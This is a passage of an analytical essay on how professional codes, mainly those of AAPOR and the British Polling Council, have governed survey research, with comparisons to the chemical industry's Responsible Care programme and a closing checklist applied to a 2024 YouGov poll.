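# How Well Professional Self-Regulation Has Governed Research Technologies

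## What a professional code is and how its record can be judged

A professional code is a set of written rules that a professional body draws up and enforces for its own field, without the force of law. Doctors, lawyers and architects have such codes, as do opinion pollsters, market researchers and scientists. The codes of these last three groups deal largely with the use of research tools, such as how to pick people for a survey, what to tell them, and which details of a method to publish with the result. Self-regulation means that the people whose conduct is at issue make and enforce the rules.

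Market research has long regulated itself. ESOMAR, its international association, shares a code with the International Chamber of Commerce. The code is more than 70 years old, and over 60 associations in more than 50 countries recognise it. The Insights Association, the trade's American body, declares its support for self-regulation in the preface to its *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026).

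### Who writes a code and who enforces it

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main US association of survey researchers, and it publishes enough about its procedures for an outsider to follow them. Its Standards Committee reviews the association's code every five years. In the latest review, according to *Your Vote Matters* (2026), members commented on a draft, the Executive Council unanimously approved a revised text, and the membership then voted on it. AAPOR expects every survey researcher, member or not, to follow the resulting document, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026).

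The people who write AAPOR's code, judge cases under it and might face complaints themselves are all colleagues. Under the bylaws in AAPOR's *Who We Are*, members subscribe to the code when they join, and the Executive Council can suspend or expel a member who breaks it if two-thirds of the councillors present agree. Members elect the council, and only paid-up members can stand. The bylaws include a modest safeguard against one faction taking over. If commercial researchers have held the vice-presidency, which leads to the presidency, for two years running, the next nominees must come from universities, government or non-profits, and the same applies in reverse.

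Professional bodies do not mean to enforce everything they put in a code. Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, separates a code's prescriptions from its sanctions, and notes that prescriptions can range from ideals to strict requirements. The American Institute of Architects, for example, sorts its provisions into canons (broad principles), ethical standards (goals) and rules of conduct, and disciplines members only for breaking a rule of conduct.

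### Law, employers and funders

A law binds everyone in a territory, and the state can fine or imprison people who break it. A professional body has much weaker powers of enforcement. AAPOR condemns the old practices of disguising sales pitches and appeals for donations as questionnaires. According to Timothy Johnson's chapter in Smith's *A Meeting Place and More…* (2020), a history that AAPOR commissioned, disguised sales pitches had become illegal by 2001, but disguised fundraising had not, and AAPOR could do little more than send letters about it.

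Some codes acquire legal force. Lichtenberg reports that in every US state the supreme court adopts the lawyers' code as a binding court rule, and a grievance committee under the court's authority can disbar an offender. The medical code has less legal force. The American Medical Association can at most expel a doctor, who may go on practising unless a state licensing board revokes the licence, although the board may treat the association's code as evidence of good practice. Pollsters have no licensing board, and anyone can run a poll. AAPOR forbids its members to cite membership as proof of competence because it does not certify anyone's competence.

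An employer's rules apply only to its own staff, but they can restrict what research those staff do. In 2009 Johns Hopkins University suspended Gilbert Burnham's right to lead research on people, after finding that the questionnaires for a survey in Iraq had space for respondents' names, which the approved plan ruled out. AAPOR had censured Burnham weeks earlier for withholding details of the method, but unlike the university, it could not stop the research.

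Funders attach conditions to their money. Writers in The New Atlantis, a US magazine, say the typical penalties for misconduct are a few years of supervision on publicly funded projects and a temporary bar on receiving government grants directly, which they consider too light. A funder that can impose such penalties is a gatekeeper, meaning a body that can refuse something a researcher needs, such as money, data or publication.

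### The tools, and some survey terms

Practitioners have tried to govern several research technologies through self-regulation. These include sample surveys, now often run on online panels, and experiments on people, which usually need approval from an ethics board, a committee that reviews studies before they start. Biologists voluntarily restricted gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms, in the 1970s before governments had rules for it. Trial reporting covers what doctors publish, or leave out, about tests of a treatment. The newest technology is generative AI, software that produces text, data or analysis on request, which researchers can use in nearly all of the other work.

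Survey codes use terms such as "random sample" and "opt-in panel". To draw a random sample, a researcher selects by chance from a list that covers the population, such as all postal addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known, non-zero probability of selection. Pollsters need to know that probability to calculate a margin of error. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, often for payment, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to be in it.

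Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If adults under 40 make up 45% of the population but only 30% of the respondents, the pollster counts each young respondent as 1.5 people (45 divided by 30) and each older one as about 0.79 (55 divided by 70). This corrects for age but not for differences nobody measured, for instance if the young people who volunteer for surveys are unusually political.

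The newer terms "synthetic respondent" and "bogus respondent" are easy to confuse. A synthetic respondent is an AI model's output presented as the answer a person would give, a practice also called "silicon sampling". A bogus respondent is a bot or a dishonest person passing as a genuine participant without the researcher's knowledge. Courtright reports in *Code in Action* that synthetic respondents and simulated personas are now common in market research conference talks and product development. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, said in May 2026 that Pew does not use synthetic respondents, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

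Synthetic and bogus respondents call for different rules. Researchers who use synthetic respondents know it and can be required to disclose it, as AAPOR has done since June 2026. Researchers may not know that they have bogus respondents, so a code can at most require them to report whether anyone looked for bots and fabricated profiles, removed people who finished implausibly fast, or contacted participants again to confirm who they were.

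### The chain a code depends on

Lichtenberg answers the familiar complaint that decent people do not need codes and unscrupulous people ignore them. She argues that most people fall somewhere in between and break rules when the temptation is large, the harm to others looks slight and they risk little by doing so. A code can keep them to the rules, but only if a series of conditions is met.

A professional code has to bind someone and set duties that another person can check. The American Medical Association once declared "sexual misconduct" unethical without defining it. Lichtenberg calls this all but useless, since each doctor could decide that the term did not apply. A later version specified that it meant any sexual contact during the doctor–patient relationship. Someone also has to find breaches, a committee has to reach a verdict, and the penalty has to hurt. The judges have to be independent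 enough of the accused, and of the accused's clients, to rule against them.

These conditions work like links in a chain, and some made-up numbers show why one weak link is enough. Suppose a research firm is thinking of breaking a rule. The chance that anyone finds out is 10%. If someone does, the chance of a verdict against the firm is 50%. A verdict would cost it £200,000 in lost contracts. The expected cost of breaking the rule is

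0.10 × 0.50 × £200,000 = £10,000.

If the breach saves the firm £15,000, the firm comes out ahead on average, even though the penalty is more than thirteen times the saving. Because the terms are multiplied together, a near-zero value for one makes the expected cost small even when the others are high. If the chance of detection falls to 1%, the expected cost falls to £1,000, and the penalty would have to reach £3 million to cancel the saving. If the firm's clients do not care what the association thinks, the penalty is zero and so is the expected cost, however good the investigators are.

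Raising one term can also lower another. If an association doubled the penalty to £400,000, its committee might become so nervous about ruining a colleague that it convicted in 20% of cases instead of 50%, and the expected cost would drop to £8,000. A lack of independence also lowers the chance of conviction.

This calculation leaves out people's fear of their peers' disapproval, which may influence them more than any formal sanction. It also treats the £15,000 as fixed, but Lichtenberg argues that such costs often depend on what competitors do. Giving up a dubious advertising practice is expensive for a firm that does it alone and costs almost nothing if every competitor gives it up too. Complying with a code therefore becomes more expensive as more people ignore it.

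### Two views of what professions are for

How much we should expect of self-regulation depends partly on what we think a profession is. In *Professional Ethics*, Abbott (1983) calls the two traditional explanations functionalist and monopolist.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons is the standard source for the functionalist account of professions. In *The Professions and Social Structure*, Parsons (1939) argued that a doctor's or lawyer's authority comes from technical competence in a limited field, which the client lacks, and that professionals behave well largely because they want standing among their colleagues. "Doctors are not altruists", Parsons wrote. Their ambition is much like a businessman's, but in a well-ordered profession they satisfy it by doing good work that colleagues recognise. Where recognition does not depend on good work, people cut corners, especially if they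 run little risk of losing their position. On this view, members of a profession share a reputation, so their association has good reason to punish a cheat, who damages everyone. AAPOR described its enforcement in similar terms when it censured a polling firm in 2009, saying that its only aim was public confidence in opinion research.

The sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson argued for the monopolist view in 1977, claiming that professions in England and the United States organised to win a sheltered market by tying good positions to credentials they controlled and persuading the state to guarantee the arrangement. In *Professions Today*, Larson (2018) now thinks she overstated how united and consistent the professions were, and that her account fits Germany, where the state took the lead, much less well. She stands by the link between credentials and protected markets. The economist Milton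 Friedman wrote that licensing almost inevitably gives a group of producers a monopoly at the public's expense. *Thinkers of Freedom and IJ* reproduces the passage with approval; its publisher, the Institute for Justice, is an advocacy group that opposes much occupational licensing.

Friedman was criticising licensing, and pollsters are not licensed, so the monopolist view applies to them in a weaker form. A code may reassure clients, and an association funded by its members' dues may be reluctant to investigate those members. Muzio (2025), in *From Guardianship to Complicity*, combines the two views in the idea of a "regulative bargain", in which the state protects a profession's market and the profession commits itself to quality and public service. Survey researchers never received that protection, so reputation is their main reason to keep the commitment. The two camps therefore disagree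 about the effect of publicity. Concern for reputation favours enforcement if the public takes an exposed cheat as a sign of vigilance, but it favours silence if the public concludes that the whole field is corrupt.

### Why a short list of punishments proves little

It is hard to judge a professional code by counting punishments. According to Johnson's chapter in Smith, AAPOR typically investigated three or four complaints a year over several decades, and many turned out not to be violations. That is a tiny number for a national industry, and it could mean either that researchers mostly behave or that hardly anyone is checking.

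A count of censures alone cannot show how common misconduct is, because it also depends on how many breaches are detected and how many of those lead to a verdict. Suppose an association issues two censures in a decade. Forty breaches, with a 10% chance of detection and a 50% chance of a verdict once detected, would produce two censures on average. So would four breaches that were all detected, with the same chance of a verdict. Abbott's comparison of professions suggests that this problem occurs in practice, since he found that enforcement of ethics codes depends on how visible a breach is.

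Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. Journals retract (formally withdraw) papers far more often than they used to. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, found that the number of journals issuing retractions had grown dramatically, while the number of retractions per retracting journal had not. That pattern looks more like journals starting to police themselves than like scientists behaving worse. Retractions have since risen much further, to almost 8,000 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch data reported by The Scientist. The magazine gives two possible explanations, that editors are finally cleaning up the record and that misconduct may be growing. Fanelli's evidence predates that spike by ten years, so it cannot settle what caused it.

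A better measure is the compliance rate, the share of cases covered by a rule in which people followed it. Measuring it requires examining ordinary cases as well as those that drew a complaint. AAPOR came close to doing this after the 2008 presidential primaries, when it asked 21 firms that had published pre-election polls how they had done the work, and only one refused. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many firms had published those details before their professional association asked for them.

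## Who is bound by a voluntary code

AAPOR sent its questions to those 21 firms whether or not any of their staff were members. Most voluntary codes have a narrower scope. A professional body can bind individuals, who accept the code when they join, or firms, whose signature covers all their employees. It can also claim authority over a whole field, including people who never agreed to the code.

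The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asks its members to subscribe to a code, but it also holds nonmembers to professional standards. Its members, who numbered about 2,400 in 2018, join as individuals. Employers pay the dues for nearly half, but according to AAPOR's commissioned history only the individual subscribes to the code, so a company can pay for twenty memberships without committing itself to the code. In the 1990s, after a complaint about a pollster who was not a member, the Executive Council decided that professional standards were universal. The three best-known targets of its public censure since then (the pollster Frank Luntz, Gilbert Burnham and the polling firm Strategic Vision) were all nonmembers.

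A strict rule is harder to write when a code claims to cover more researchers. In 2015 AAPOR's members approved a revised code that gave people invited to take part in research a right to know who was sponsoring it. So many members objected that the council suspended the provision. A committee then concluded that researchers whose work goes before an ethics board routinely disclose the sponsor but others do not, and that AAPOR would be overreaching if it required those others to do so. The replacement, which members approved that November, forbids false claims about sponsorship but lets a researcher decline to name the sponsor if the answer would bias responses or "does not serve research objectives".

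### The campaign against fake surveys

The best test of AAPOR's claim to authority over the whole field is its campaign against sales pitches and fundraising disguised as surveys, which survey researchers call "sugging" and "frugging". AAPOR members were complaining about both as early as the 1940s.

Tom W. Smith, who chaired the Standards Committee, reported in 1991 that he had written to the offenders and received one reply, which defended the practice. His successors kept sending letters, with little sign of effect. By 1994 one councillor thought AAPOR was "beating its head against a wall" and should protect its own reputation instead.

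Several people proposed public shaming. AAPOR's newsletter printed a mocking list of the "Worst Dressed Polls" in 1991. In 1999 the pollster Warren Mitofsky drew up procedures for a list of organisations that AAPOR would ask people not to do business with, and consulted a lawyer about it. The next year he gave the incoming associate chair, Janice Ballou, a "hefty box" of disguised appeals that another member had been collecting. Ballou set out to put the names of those responsible on AAPOR's website.

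Then the targets objected. In 2001 the Free Speech Coalition informed AAPOR that it had told its members to ignore the letters, citing their constitutional right to free speech. Action on Smoking and Health, an anti-smoking group, threatened AAPOR with legal liability. AAPOR stopped posting names and no longer pursued fundraisers aggressively. Scott Keeter, then the standards chair, explained in the newsletter that the council considered the policy unenforceable and that members were divided about it.

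Complaints continued, and in 2006 the committee drafted a gentler letter, partly because some of the mailings looked like half-genuine surveys. In 2013 it finished work on a complaint about disguised selling but could not find the company to notify it. In 2017 the standards chair proposed an annual list of the ten worst offenders, much like the one from 1991, and the council appointed a new committee to recommend concrete steps. That committee had not finished by early 2020. Johnson, who chaired the Standards Committee in 2011–12, admits in the AAPOR history that later committees did not always know what earlier ones had tried.

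In terms of the chain in the previous section, AAPOR could detect violations but had no penalty for them. The evidence arrived in members' letterboxes, and one member filled a box with it. A charity that raises money with a fake questionnaire does not need pollsters' approval, and its donors have probably never heard of AAPOR. Publishing names was the one measure that might have hurt offenders, but it also exposed AAPOR to a lawsuit. It is unknown whether the letters deterred anyone, because the belief that disguised selling and fundraising were still growing in 2020 rests on members' impressions.

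### Push polls

A push poll is a negative campaign call disguised as a poll. To spread a damaging story, the caller might ask whether you would be more or less likely to vote for a candidate "if you knew" that the candidate had cheated on a spouse. AAPOR's council condemned the practice in January 1996 as "political telemarketing", arguing that it misled respondents and discouraged people from taking part in real surveys.

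Against push polling, AAPOR relied more on public statements than on letters to offenders. After reports of the practice before the South Carolina Republican primary in February 2000, AAPOR's president, Michael Traugott, asked every presidential candidate to pledge not to use it and to disown any independent group that did. Candidates were a sensible target because, unlike anonymous call centres, they have reputations to lose. AAPOR issued another statement in 2004, about calls in Flagstaff, Arizona. In 2007 it revised its position to help people tell push polls from message testing, in which a campaign asks a genuine sample how it reacts to possible lines of attack. The two can sound alike to the person who answers the phone. In 2015 AAPOR revised its position again to take account of political groups with no formal tie to a candidate, which a candidate's pledge would not bind.

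AAPOR also condemned a firm by name, finding in May 2000 that Campaign Tel had given people's survey answers and identities to the Wisconsin Republican Party for a get-out-the-vote drive without asking their consent. Even so, the AAPOR history lists push polls, disguised selling and disguised fundraising as unresolved problems, and gives the same reason for all three, which is that the people who use these techniques think they work.

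### Signing up firms

In 2010 AAPOR's president, Peter Miller, proposed a different approach, the Transparency Initiative, in which organisations promise to publish their methods routinely. Only organisations can join. More than 80 endorsed the idea at the outset, but in a first trial most participants could not easily comply, largely because they had to deposit the methods of every survey in a central archive. AAPOR dropped that requirement and later the membership fee. It still audits members every two years and does not admit organisations that are the subject of an unresolved complaint.

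AAPOR's initiative opened in 2014, took in 78 members in its first year and had nearly 100 by March 2020. Universities and non-profits are overrepresented, while media organisations and commercial firms are underrepresented. Federal agencies, which run some of the largest American surveys, cannot take part. Johnson concludes that the initiative has yet to reach much beyond organisations that already employ AAPOR members. AAPOR therefore gained a firmer commitment from a smaller group, many of whom probably had less need of it than those who stayed out.

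### Who joins when nobody checks

A voluntary code can also have the opposite problem, which economists call adverse selection, where the wrong firms are keenest to join. Suppose that membership of a scheme costs £5,000 a year and that nobody checks whether members follow the code. Clients already trust a careful firm, so the badge would bring it only £4,000 of extra business and it doesn't join. A careless firm with a poor reputation gains £30,000 from the badge and joins. If the association checked, and following the code properly would cost the careless firm £40,000, it would lose £15,000 by joining and would stay away. Clients could then use the badge to identify careful firms, which would give those firms more reason to want it. A related problem, moral hazard, is that firms can make less effort after joining because the badge protects them from criticism.

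The best evidence comes from the chemical industry, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions. The industry's main US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The association required every member to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no emission targets. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year, nobody from outside had to verify it, and the association expelled no one for falling short during the 1990s.

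King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then scored the plant by how far it was above or below that figure. Firms with worse scores and firms in dirtier branches were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Membership therefore attracted both firms that wanted to repair that reputation and firms that wanted to be protected by it.

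Members did not improve faster than non-members. In King and Lenox's simpler models, members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant in models that controlled for each firm's or plant's fixed characteristics. Those models are a weak test because they rely only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox also note that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, and are confident only that the programme did not make members improve faster.

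A later study over a longer period, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), reached a harsher conclusion. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and separated the programme's effect from differences in the kind of firm that joins by using instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap amounts to roughly four years of progress. This looks like moral hazard, although the estimate depends on the instruments being valid.

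### Would penalties or inspectors help?

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash that compared four trade-association programmes and covered more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, and in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox rightly treats this only as a likely explanation, because the four programmes differ in many other ways. Lenox also acknowledges that expulsion does nothing about firms that never joined.

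Outside inspection has a mixed record. By 2002, Responsible Care was answering its critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it made outside certification compulsory. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits research by King and Lenox with helping the programme achieve its promise. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. One possible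 reason is that a company can have the management system that inspectors check for without cutting its emissions.

Government oversight seems to matter more. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. The second finding suggests that plants that promise under threat often do so only to make the threat go away. Plants with a poor compliance history, which most needed regulating, were significantly less likely to follow through.

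### How far this applies to research

According to Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Pollsters, like chemical companies, have a collective reputation to protect, because few people can tell one polling firm's methods from another's.

But polling has no equivalent of the emissions register. Election polls can eventually be checked against a result, but most surveys can't, so it is much harder to find out whether the members of a polling scheme are better or worse than the firms outside it. The presence of universities in the Transparency Initiative suggests that it may attract better pollsters, the opposite of the pattern in Responsible Care, since publishing your methods is awkward if you have something to hide. This is weak evidence, because universities don't necessarily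 do good surveys.

King and Lenox note that people who share a fishery suffer directly when someone overfishes, whereas chemical companies suffer from pollution mainly through damage to their reputation, which they can also protect with public relations. Survey researchers are more like the fishermen, because they all depend on the public's willingness to answer questions, and every fake survey reduces it. They therefore have a stronger motive to enforce their code than the chemical industry had. However, the worst offenders are fundraisers and campaigners, who do not belong to the association and will not need those respondents for future research.

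### Gatekeepers

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Their example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Polling has no such regulator, but pollsters and academics depend on others to publish their work.

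AAPOR has used journal requirements to good effect with response rates. If researchers call 1,000 eligible households, reach 500 and interview 200, the cooperation rate is 40% of the households reached, but the response rate is 20% of all the households called. In the 1990s researchers often confused the two. In 1998 AAPOR published *Standard Definitions*, a manual that defines how to calculate each rate, and worked with its own journal, *Public Opinion Quarterly*, to apply it to submitted papers. By 2020 several other journals requested or required the formulas, including the *American Political Science Review* and the medical journal *JAMA*. Researchers who have never heard of AAPOR's code follow this part of it because they want to be published. Johnson calls the manual probably the Standards Committee's most successful undertaking, a fair judgement given how the letters fared.

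Newspapers and poll aggregators (websites that average many polls) have similar leverage over pollsters who want publicity. An editor who refuses any poll without a published method imposes a disclosure rule on members and non-members alike, without a hearing. But the editor loses a story, which a rival may run anyway. Journals can also fail to require disclosure. *The Lancet* published Burnham's Iraq survey without insisting on full details of the method, which left AAPOR to ask for them afterwards.

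An archive has less leverage over pollsters if it needs their data more than they need the archive, and AAPOR gave up compulsory deposits when organisations found them too burdensome. Gatekeepers such as archives and editors also cannot stop work that is never submitted to them, such as a private poll for a client or a fundraising letter with a questionnaire on the front.

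## What the rules require: disclosure or quality

A quality rule governs how researchers do their work, such as by requiring random samples, while a disclosure rule only requires them to report how they did it and leaves readers to judge its quality. An editor who rejects only polls that don't disclose their methods will still print a bad poll if the pollster describes it honestly. Whoever writes a code has to decide whether that is good enough.

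Suppose a firm interviews 500 visitors to a political party's website and reports that 80% of them like the party's tax plan. The firm would violate a code that required random samples, but it would comply with a disclosure rule by reporting where it found the 500 people.

AAPOR's code has rules on both disclosure and quality, but the quality rules are loosely worded. In the 2021 version, members promise to use only methods that are fit for purpose "in our professional judgment", and not to "knowingly" choose methods that yield misleading conclusions. To find a member in violation of these rules, a committee would have to prove what the member was thinking. The disclosure rules are a numbered list, so anyone can see whether an item is missing. All three of AAPOR's best-known censures were for withholding details of a method.

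Preferring disclosure is reasonable because survey methods change, and a code that prescribed the best method of 1960 would be long out of date. Colleagues who will never agree on what makes a good survey may still agree that everyone should disclose their methods. But disclosure leaves the judging to people who often can't do it. Few newspaper readers can tell from a list of weighting variables whether the weights were sensible.

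### How the list grew

AAPOR's members discussed a code in the late 1940s and adopted one in 1960. According to Johnson's chapter in Smith, it was a statement of general ethical practice and included no research procedures. Members argued early on about whether to set standards for the work itself or only for disclosure, a question Johnson describes as still controversial. In 1986 AAPOR added a section on minimum disclosure. The *Open Letter on Public Polling* reproduces an older version of the disclosure list, which begins with who sponsored the survey, who conducted it and the exact wording of the questions.

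Since 2004 AAPOR's bylaws have required regular reviews of the code, although AAPOR (2026) is now dropping the fixed five-year cycle. The 2010 review considerably lengthened the list of required disclosures. Research Live's *Poll transparency top priority in AAPOR code revision* reported that pollsters would have to disclose who paid for a survey, what incentives they offered, how they built their weights and how they recruited any online panel.

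The 2010 code also split the list into two tiers. Pollsters must publish the first tier with the results, but need only supply the second within 30 days of a request. In the 2021 version, the second tier includes the figures needed to calculate a response rate, the number of people behind each subgroup result, and enough detail to replicate any statistical model. The split keeps the published statement to a manageable length, but it lets pollsters withhold the second tier until someone asks, and a 30-day wait can take up much of an election campaign. Council minutes record considerable disagreement about the split.

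### Margins of error for volunteers

In 2015 AAPOR changed its position on opt-in samples. The usual 95% margin of error for a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of people in a simple random sample. With 1,000 people it is about 3.1 points, and with 10,000 about 1 point. A pollster can put an opt-in sample through the same formula, but the formula assumes that chance picked the respondents. Suppose true support for a policy is 50%, and the volunteers are 2 points keener than everyone else even after weighting. A sample of 1,000 would typically show 52%, plus or minus 3.1, a range that includes the truth. A sample of 10,000 would show 52%, plus or minus 1, which excludes it. The larger poll looks more reliable and is more misleading.

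AAPOR's 2015 code revision replaced a quality rule with a disclosure rule. Before then, AAPOR did not allow pollsters to publish measures of precision for opt-in samples. The revised code allows such measures if the pollster describes in detail the underlying model, the checks on its assumptions and the calculation. AAPOR also advised against calling the result a "margin of error".

The change has a sound statistical basis, since a good model can sometimes help estimate the error in a volunteer sample, but there were other considerations. Scott Keeter's chapter in Smith describes a debate, running since 2001, about whether an opt-in sample could be scientific. Some members warned against calling such surveys unscientific because of the effect on colleagues who used them and on researchers who might otherwise join. The council concluded that a method should be fit for its purpose.

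Another demand in the 2015 revision was softened before the text reached the members. The drafters wanted researchers to give others access to their datasets, but the council doubted that many organisations could or would do so. The compromise requires whoever commissioned a published survey to explain why its data must stay closed.

### The duty to name the sponsor

AAPOR's retreat over sponsorship, mentioned in the previous section, concerned what researchers tell the people they interview. The original 2015 text gave potential participants the right to a description of the research that would let them make a free and informed decision. The description had to include "the purpose of the research, who is conducting and sponsoring it", the risks, and the protection of personal information.

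The council does not seem to have expected trouble over the sponsorship clause. It accepted the whole revision unanimously in January, and AAPOR's *Executive Council Minutes January 8, 2015* (2015) record concerns about other matters, such as how a pollster would estimate the share of the population a sample missed. But during the members' vote, the clause dominated AAPOR's email list for several weeks, and 22 members commented on it specifically. The members still passed the revision in April, and the council suspended the clause only afterwards.

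The committee that rewrote the clause had nine members. AAPOR's *Update on the Code Review* (2015) lists four from private research firms, three from federal agencies, one from Indiana University and one from RTI International, a non-profit institute, so commercial pollsters did not have a majority. Some members felt that the clause might limit how researchers could design studies. According to AAPOR's *Executive Council Minutes August 20, 2015* (2015), several also rejected the idea that participants have a "right" to information about the research. They also found the clause contradictory because it asserted a right and then allowed exceptions. The council accepted the committee's text unanimously.

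The April text required researchers to volunteer the information before the interview, but the November replacement requires them only to answer truthfully if a participant asks. They may decline under the exceptions for bias and research objectives, or if the answer could harm someone. The June 2026 code keeps this wording.

This change could be seen as either correcting the rule or weakening it. The argument that naming a sponsor biases answers is a good one. If an interviewer begins by saying that a soft-drink company is paying for the survey, people may praise its drinks out of politeness, or criticize them. This bias would remain even if every firm named its sponsors. In its guidance on push polls, AAPOR (2022) accepts that legitimate political pollsters often choose not to name their client.

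But the risk of bias justifies only delaying disclosure. An interviewer could name the sponsor after the last question, and the new text doesn't require that either. The exception for research objectives is much too wide, since a researcher can nearly always claim that an awkward disclosure does not serve the research. The committee's complaint about overreach is also weak, because a code that demands only what everyone already does changes nothing. AAPOR did not limit itself to common practice when it standardised response rates. The April clause needed correcting, but AAPOR gave up more than the correction required.

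The code still requires pollsters to name the sponsor when they release results, so readers of published polls lost nothing. But participants in private surveys may now never learn who the sponsor was.

### A badge for openness

The failure to agree on what makes a good survey also shaped the Transparency Initiative. Keeter writes that the initiative gave AAPOR a way to influence the debate about quality without separating good research from bad, and so without becoming the "poll police". Peter Miller proposed it partly because he worried about fraud and the amount of undocumented survey data reaching the public.

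AAPOR's web page *Transparency Initiative* lists the scheme's entry requirements. An organisation picks two of its own survey reports that meet the disclosure list and signs an agreement confirming that the staff who release its public reports know the rules. Two committee members read the reports, and the organisation can fix any gaps they find and resubmit. Once admitted, it may display the initiative's logo, and an audit every two years repeats the check on two recent reports. A client may keep a survey private, but the member must still give the client all the details.

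These checks are light. A firm that publishes 50 polls a year produces 100 between reviews, and the committee reads two of them. The results are still informative, because they come from organisations that volunteered to be open. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* (2020) reports that in the 2019 round most organisations passed cleanly, 11 passed with minor suggestions and two needed major revisions. Common faults included omitting the source of the weighting figures or the languages interviewers offered, and misleadingly describing the precision of opt-in samples. Even these willing firms evidently had trouble with the 2015 rule on precision.

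Membership has fallen from a peak of nearly 100. AAPOR's *Our Collective Impact* counted 91 verified companies in 2025, and AAPOR's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) gives 84 members, including four new ones. The committee completed 37 reviews that year, close to the 42 needed to review every member every two years. Joining is free, but the paperwork might put organisations off. WAPOR (2025), the World Association for Public Opinion Research, has discussed a scheme in which institutions would tick a box to confirm that they follow its code, expressly to avoid "AAPOR-style TI paperwork". Such a scheme would be easier to join but would reveal much less about its members.

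AAPOR stresses that it "makes no judgment about the approach, quality or rigor" of members' methods, but firms do not always repeat this disclaimer. When the large polling company Ipsos (2015) announced its membership, it told the press that joining symbolised its commitment to "the highest quality research". A client could easily conclude that membership certifies good work, when it is only a promise of openness.

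Britain's equivalent body is the British Polling Council (BPC), whose member firms agree to disclose how they conducted their published polls. It is stricter than AAPOR on this point. According to the council's *Making A Complaint*, it has no remit to police methods and therefore forbids members to use membership as any form of quality accreditation. It refers complaints about sampling or question wording to the Market Research Society, the UK body for market and social researchers, or to ESOMAR. Some BPC members belong to neither, so anyone who thinks one of those firms asked a loaded question has no professional body to complain to.

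### A client nobody had heard of

In January 2024 The Daily Telegraph published the first results of a large YouGov poll for the "Conservative Britain Alliance", and people began asking who the client was. The British Polling Council's *YouGov MRP poll for Conservative Britain Alliance* reports that the Alliance had no public profile or website and was not known to be registered with Companies House, the Electoral Commission or the Charities Commission.

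BPC rules require members to name the client who commissioned a poll. YouGov had done so, and had published extensive information about the poll on the day the first results appeared. The council had been advised that the Alliance really was the client, and saw no reason to think that YouGov had broken the rules. It said it would not object if more information about the Alliance came out, but that this was outside its remit.

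The council read its rule correctly. Any group of citizens may form a club without registering it, as the council pointed out, and it is not a pollster's job to investigate its clients. But readers want to know who the client is so they can judge its motives, such as why it chose that time and those questions. The name of an untraceable group doesn't help them do this, so YouGov followed the rule without serving its purpose.

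AAPOR's list would have caught this, at least on paper, because it requires pollsters to disclose the original source of funding as well as the sponsor, if the two differ. This requirement works only if the pollster knows where the money came from, and a client determined to hide its backers could lie. But the pollster would have to ask, and could turn down a client who refused to answer.

### Checking the poll against the list

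The Alliance poll is a useful test of AAPOR's 2021 list, which is longer than the BPC's rule about clients. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel. "MRP" stands for multilevel regression and post-stratification, a way of estimating results for each constituency from one national sample. The pollster first estimates how each type of person votes, then works out how many people of each type live in each constituency. If 40% of a constituency's voters are of a type that backs a party at 30%, and the other 60% are of a type that backs it at 50%, the estimate is

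0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42%.

A real model uses many more types and lets them vary by area.

The table lists the eleven items that AAPOR wants pollsters to publish with their results. It treats YouGov's account of its methods as complete and accurate, so the only failure is that the funder was not named. The last column gives defects that a poll could have even if the pollster disclosed the item in full.

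| Item | What it requires for this poll | What a full answer could leave undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data collection strategy | That this was a survey | Whether a survey suited the question |
| 2. Sponsor, pollster, original funder | YouGov and the Alliance, both named; **the source of the money, missing** | The client's reasons for paying |
| 3. Questions | Exact wording for every reported result | Leading wording; questions whose results stayed private |
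| 4. Population | Whom the poll claims to represent | Whether those people will vote |
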